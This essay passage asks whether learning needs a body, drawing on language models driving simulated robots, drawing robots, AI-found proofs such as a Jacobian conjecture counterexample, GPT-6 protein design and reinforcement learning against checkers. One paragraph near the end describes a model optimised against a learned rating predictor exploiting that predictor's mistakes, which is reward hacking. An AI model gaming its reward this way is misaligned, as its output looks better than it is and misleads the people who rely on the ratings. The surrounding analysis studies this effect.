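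Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts that figure covers. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Either way, the robot can do a useful job with its hands. Tying a bow is particularly impressive because ribbon, like dough, changes shape when handled.

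General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had them operate a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and then ten scored ones, in rooms it had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

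Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The softness of laundry might explain part of the difficulty, but it doesn't explain the failures with dishes, which are rigid.

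The piano task counted as a success if the last keys pressed matched the melody. Sudnow would probably have passed after his first year of lessons, long before he could play with a convincing beat. The task shows that a model can turn a written melody into hand movements, but it didn't test the further skill of playing the melody well.

The practice attempts gave the models real feedback, but a model kept only the files it had written, such as notes and code, for the scored attempts. It therefore could not carry over any tacit knowledge from dropping a plate, only what it could put into words or a program. This is less of a handicap than it would be for a person, because code can express some things that people find hard to put into words, such as an exact angle or speed.

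### How much the feedback helps

Removing feedback is a more direct way to measure its value. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports an experiment that did this on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The model normally received feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. Without it, the success rate on following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes, and the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

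The drop in success might come from just one task in ten, so the extra time and decisions are stronger evidence. Remembering earlier attempts also helped the model use feedback. It put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had this memory, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement.

In another task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the researchers told it to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The article concludes that such models lack physical common sense. But a model that can write a recipe surely has the information that people lift pots by their handles. The model failed to use that information until someone prompted it, as models also did when they listed properties or continued captions.

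On RoboColiseum, specialised systems still did better than the language models at handling objects, such as when opening doors or pouring, while the language models were better at understanding instructions and space. Performance also depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. In July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

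Toropov's results with a two-armed robot suggest that written descriptions are a poor substitute for camera images. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two tests when it used camera images, but only 25% of the time on the easier test when it used written descriptions. With the written descriptions, it also had to choose from ready-made movements, which may explain some of the gap.

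Scores from a few months ago may be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five benchmarks and reports that in November 2026 the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. The two highest-ranked systems were general language models, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, though most tasks with real robots remained unsolved.

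That ranking supports the view that human-made records contain much of what a body would teach. Training mainly on what people had written, drawn and filmed evidently gave these models a lot that is useful for acting. The failures with pots and plates suggest that using it with a hand is a separate problem.

### Robots that draw and paint

Some of the same models have also used robots to make art. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams thought the result was astonishingly good after five iterations. This was a single demonstration by a company employee, and the picture supplied the composition. Still, making repeated attempts at a painting is a form of practice, and the finished paintings in a model's training data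 record very little of the practice behind them.

GPT-4 had earlier directed a humanoid robot called Alter3 in short mimes, such as taking a selfie or moving like a ghost, with no extra training. *From text to motion* takes this as a sign that the model had learned a great deal about movement from descriptions. This is surprising because GPT-4 was weakest on movement when it rated words. However, a convincing ghost mime may need only a few well-known gestures.

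*An Embodied Companion for Visual Storytelling* (Tresset and Wulfmeier, 2026), by an artist and a Google DeepMind researcher, is the most detailed account of a drawing robot. They connected Gemini to a small arm that draws with a pen in a 17 by 13 centimetre space. The artist talks to the robot, called Companion, and adds his own lines to the drawing. Once he drew a car rather high on the page. Companion interpreted it as floating, drew a figure rising on a cloud beside it, and told a story in which both disappear into the sky. When he suggested redrawing a character closer to a falling feather, Companion gave the character a very long arm instead.

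Companion learned to draw in this style from examples in its instructions, and Tresset and Wulfmeier tested what those examples had to contain. When they gave it only pictures of subjects such as trees and flowers, its drawings were fragmented or abstract. When each picture came with a written method for drawing it, Companion drew recognisable figures and drew new subjects in the same way. They conclude that style is better taught as a way of acting than as a picture to aim for.

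This is weaker support than it looks for the view that finished works leave out the skill, because the methods came from the language model itself. The researchers had asked it to look at each drawing and write down a simple way to make it. The pictures therefore contained enough information for the model to work out a method, but when it received the pictures alone, it either didn't work one out or didn't use it.

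### What the arm contributes

Seven experts, five of them curators, judged Companion's drawings on scales from 1 to 7. Their scores averaged 6.0 for a distinct aesthetic identity, 5.86 for originality, 5.71 for overall quality and 4.71 for the impression of conscious intent. Some compared the drawings to cave art, Klee or Basquiat.

The experts also agreed fairly closely. On aesthetic identity, two scores of 5, three of 6 and two of 7 would produce the reported average and spread. The paper gives an agreement score of 0.67 for this scale, where 1 is perfect. The score is usually

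agreement = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1) / 12)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and A the number of points on the scale. With s = 0.81 and A = 7, it comes to 1 − 0.66/4, or about 0.84. The published figure is what the formula gives for a five-point scale, so the experts probably agreed more than the paper suggests.

The experts' praise doesn't show that the robot's body helped, because they rated only Companion's work. They also knew the artist's earlier robots and could watch videos of this one drawing, which could have influenced their ratings. One expert admired its "hesitant, accumulated lines". Viewers may sense a hand feeling its way, as McClelland would expect, but some of that hesitation comes from loose joints and a flexible frame, which the artist deliberately uses for effect.

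Companion learned little from its robot arm. When the artist had not touched the paper, the system updated itself from a simulated copy of the drawing instead of looking at the real one, so it had no information about what the pen had done. Once, it drew a circle that failed to enclose some earlier shapes, and it corrected this only after the artist told it to look. Newer versions of Gemini also drew much better than older ones with the same arm, so the improvement came from the language model. For example, a drawing of an asteroid scene was unrecognisable with Gemini 1.5 Flash but clear with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

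The two researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT to illustrate the same fables, sentence and song as ordinary digital images. Neither managed to tell a whole fable in one picture, and the researchers found the style traditional. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robot arm, because Companion also builds its pictures line by line, which a program can do on a screen. A better comparison would take little extra work. The system already keeps a simulated copy of each drawing, so the experts could have judged printouts of these copies next to the robot's drawings, without knowing which were which.

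*Designing a Rashomon Machine* (Bossema, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which older adults made collages with a robot arm. The robot, which had a camera and a vision-language model, made suggestions, told stories and drew on the artwork. The participants liked its contributions but found it insensitive to what they were trying to do. The researchers conclude that vision-language models have only a limited understanding of embodied creative experience because they learn from "disembodied" data.

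The participants' complaint may have a simpler cause than the lack of a body, since a human stranger who drew on someone's collage might be just as insensitive to their intentions. The course took place in 2024, so its results may not apply to current models.

Bossema and colleagues propose improving the prompt rather than the robot's body. Their prompt directs the model to the materials, space, timing, symbolism and social setting of the work. In an example based on photographs of a drawing in progress, the system offered remarks such as "Rubbing the chalk side reveals the paper's rough grain." This is true, and someone drawing with chalk could use it. If such prompts make the robot a better partner, some of its apparent lack of bodily understanding came from earlier prompts that failed to elicit what the model had already learned.

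None of these art projects compared a model that had robot experience to an otherwise identical copy without it. Adding a third copy to the baking-scene comparison suggested earlier would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of recordings. The first copy would knead dough with a robot arm, choosing its own movements. The second would receive everything the first copy's camera and sensors recorded, including the movements, but wouldn't choose any movements itself. The third would have neither the arm nor the recordings. If the second copy made as few mistakes in its scenes as the first, and both made fewer than the third, recordings of another copy's kneading would be enough to teach a model about dough.

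## Discoveries in mathematics and biology by systems without bodies

Some researchers think that even mathematics rests on having a body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argue that people understand numbers through metaphors from physical experience. In these metaphors, adding is putting two piles together or walking further along a path. A pile can't contain −3 apples, but on the path −3 is three steps back from the start. Multiplying by −1 is then half a turn about the start, which takes 3 to −3. Two quarter turns make half a turn, so a quarter turn can stand for multiplying by the square root of −1.

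Mathematicians' descriptions of their own thinking give this idea some support. Jacques Hadamard's 1945 book on mathematical invention includes a letter from Albert Einstein, who reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Its elements were "of visual and some of muscular type", and he had to search for words afterwards. Most of the mathematicians Hadamard asked in America also described vague images. But George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols, and George Pólya found words helpful, so muscular imagery was not universal even among people.

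In 2026, a system without a body did original research in mathematics, which should have been impossible if mathematical discovery requires bodily experience.

### Three points that land in the same place

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had used the company's language model Fable 5. The problem had been open since 1939, according to Fortune (2026), and other people had verified the result by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

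The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn several numbers, such as x, y and z, into the same number of new ones using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map at a point is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes there, with a minus sign if it also reverses left and right. Where this factor isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and a map of the same kind can undo it. With one variable, this is true because a graph with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line that never returns to the same height.

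On his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao gives the map that refutes the conjecture in three dimensions. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the last is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

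Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a map like this can have degree 18, which allows 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them must vanish, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 equations and 120 coefficients, which is the count for a single polynomial, but the conclusion is the same.) Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

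Mathematicians have since explained why such a map can exist, using an idea from school algebra. A cubic with three roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways:

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

Three different pairs of factors therefore multiply to the same cubic. But a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so as long as the two factors share no root, someone who knows roughly which root was in the linear factor can still identify it. Multiplication is then reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires. Tao shows that a suitable slice of the set of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and that Fable's formula follows after simple changes of variable. He calls this last step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

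Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, object that the AI didn't explain its answer. They account for which products of x, y and z appear in the map but leave its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's derivation largely fills that gap by producing the coefficients too. People came to understand the map only after the AI had found it, with some help from a chatbot that Tao used to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. The formula alone doesn't show whether Fable also reached it by thinking about cubics.

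### Hundreds of results

Many more discoveries followed, so the first is unlikely to have been luck. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

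Most of the results in OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems, are general proofs rather than counterexamples, which a program can look for by trying one candidate after another. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21% (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). The model attempted about 4,000 problems and made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven, a very high rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI says that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

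The solutions also contain ideas that mathematicians recognise and can use. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls those solutions "deeply creative". In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. People took only a week to adapt its technique and disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them.

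There is less evidence that models can change what mathematicians want to know. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about what good conjectures should be. The October results answer questions people had already asked.

Lakoff and Núñez could still be right about people, since their book explains how humans come to have mathematics. Tao's explanation supports them slightly, because he describes taking a slice of a space, spending a symmetry and gluing a piece back in, all things people do with their hands. A defender of the bodily account could add that models learn these metaphors from mathematicians' prose. Henry Wilton makes a similar point when he complains in Proofs and Prompts that the models learned by "copying the very reasoning that our community made available". But anyone who defends the account this way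 concedes that a system without a body can make discoveries if it learns from records shaped by other people's bodies, which is very close to the view that records are enough.

### Proteins nobody has felt

The results in biology concern physical things, so a learner can't reach them by reasoning from axioms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's models can design proteins using reasoning and code, without the specialised biology models that usually do this work. In the first laboratory test, described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to stick to them. For one target, the model first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow it.

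Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the success rate reflects their combined work. It is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two rates come from separate experiments, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since 35 successes in 322 attempts suggest a true rate between about 8% and 15%.

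In a second test, the models altered antibodies and similar proteins that already bound their targets, which partly explains why the success rates were much higher than in the first test. The models redesigned the three binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound.

These are real discoveries about the physical world, but they reveal little about whether a learner needs hands to understand dough. Biologists know the shapes of proteins from X-ray patterns and electron microscopes, not from touch, and a model can learn from the same measurements. But a baker learns things by hand that are rarely written down.

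### Learning by trial against a checker

None of these successes shows what models can learn from human records alone, because the models may also have learned from their own attempts. Learning this way is easy in mathematics, where a program can often check whether an attempt worked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One problem is to fill a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a program can check one by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. The proof-checking language Lean can also confirm every step of a proof.

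Developers can use such a checker to train a model as well as to test it. In a method published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model tries the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds, and success scores 1 and failure 0. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt is 0.875 above it and each of the others is 0.125 below. Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more probable and those in the others less so. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

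The model therefore needs another source for its first successes. In Go, it can start from random moves, because every game has a winner and the model can learn from the result. AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017, without any human games, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But random symbols almost never form an interesting proof, so a language model has to learn from people's mathematics before its early attempts are good enough to improve with the help of a checker.

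In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argue that this second kind of learning will matter most. They think that human data are running out as a source of improvement and don't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, so agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their leading example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

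The argument concludes too quickly that a theorem absent from the data could not be derived from it. Sauer's trick was already in published papers, and the model's achievement was to apply it to new problems. But AlphaProof shows how quickly a system's own attempts can outnumber the human examples it started from.

The kind of experience Silver and Sutton describe doesn't require a body. Their agents can act through a keyboard, much like Ma and Narayanan's programmer, who learns from a crash that the code is wrong. If the 2026 discoveries depended on such experience, they are evidence that discovery doesn't require a body, though it may still require feedback.

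The laboratories' published accounts of training make it likely that the models learned partly by trial. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taught the model to reason, and that more of this training kept improving the results. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such training raised a model's score on a hard American school competition from about 16% to over 70%, with the correctness of its final answers as the main reward. The use of a single prompt for the October results shows only that the model needed little help when it was used, not how much it had learned from people's proofs and how much by trial.

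A model's answers can also be checked against existing records. The Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict what proteins do, with rewards based on functions that experiments had already established. The model learned by trial and error, but the checks could give it only information that was already in those records.

One way to separate the two sources is to let a model without this training try many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

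1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained version solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained version's average success rate is 45%, compared with 6% for the base model. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained version can solve only the first.

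In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained against a checker did better than their base versions when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base versions overtook them when both had many. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Liu and colleagues reported the same year that longer training let a model solve some problems that its base version never solved in any number of attempts. Both groups used models much weaker than those of 2026, so how much of the recent discoveries comes from human-made data is still an open question. Repeating Yue and colleagues' test on the base version of a current model, using problems first solved after its training data ended, would help settle it.

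### Work that no program can mark

In mathematics, the axioms determine which proofs are valid. A learner who already has the axioms gains no new information from a proof checker, in the strict information-theoretic sense; the checker only saves it an enormous amount of work. A laboratory can test whether a protein binds to its target because binding depends on physical facts. The effect of a paragraph about grief depends on its readers, and nobody has axioms that determine whether it will move them.

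Programs can check some parts of creative work, such as whether a chord fits a pianist's hand, and they could simulate whether a wet dough would hold the shape of a ball. They can also check whether a chorale obeys Bach's usual rules of harmony, but a chorale that obeys them all can still be dull.

Silver and Sutton suggest that people can provide the missing feedback by responding to results, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good, instead of judging the recipe in advance. This makes sense for cakes but would be slow for novels. Reading as many novels as AlphaProof generated proofs, at ten hours each, would take a billion hours, or about 500,000 working years.

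Developers therefore often train a program to predict human ratings and use it as the checker. A model optimised strongly enough for high predicted ratings will also exploit the program's mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 stories are equally good, and the program's ratings are wrong by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated story will score about 3.2 points too high, and more attempts give more chances to find a story that the program overrates. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, even over millions of attempts, because any proof it accepts is valid.

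Such a predictor is also likely to favour standards that people already hold. One trained on the reactions of Viennese concertgoers before 1913 would probably have rated Schoenberg's music very low, since the audience rioted at his concert that year. A surprising proof doesn't have this problem, because its validity doesn't depend on whether mathematicians like it.

A model can do well in the arts without trial and error against a checker. In blind comparisons, readers preferred some passages written by models fine-tuned on an author's books to passages by trained writers. But those passages imitated established styles, while the mathematical results went beyond anything previously recorded. The success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that models will soon advance an art form in the same way.

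It also suggests a different role for the artist's body, which is to check the work rather than supply metaphors. A composer who tries a chord immediately hears how it affects them, and a novelist can notice that their own chapter bores them. These reactions can mislead, as many writers find when they show someone a draft. But a composer can consult them thousands of times a day, while a model has to rely on people's feedback or on predictions of what they would feel.
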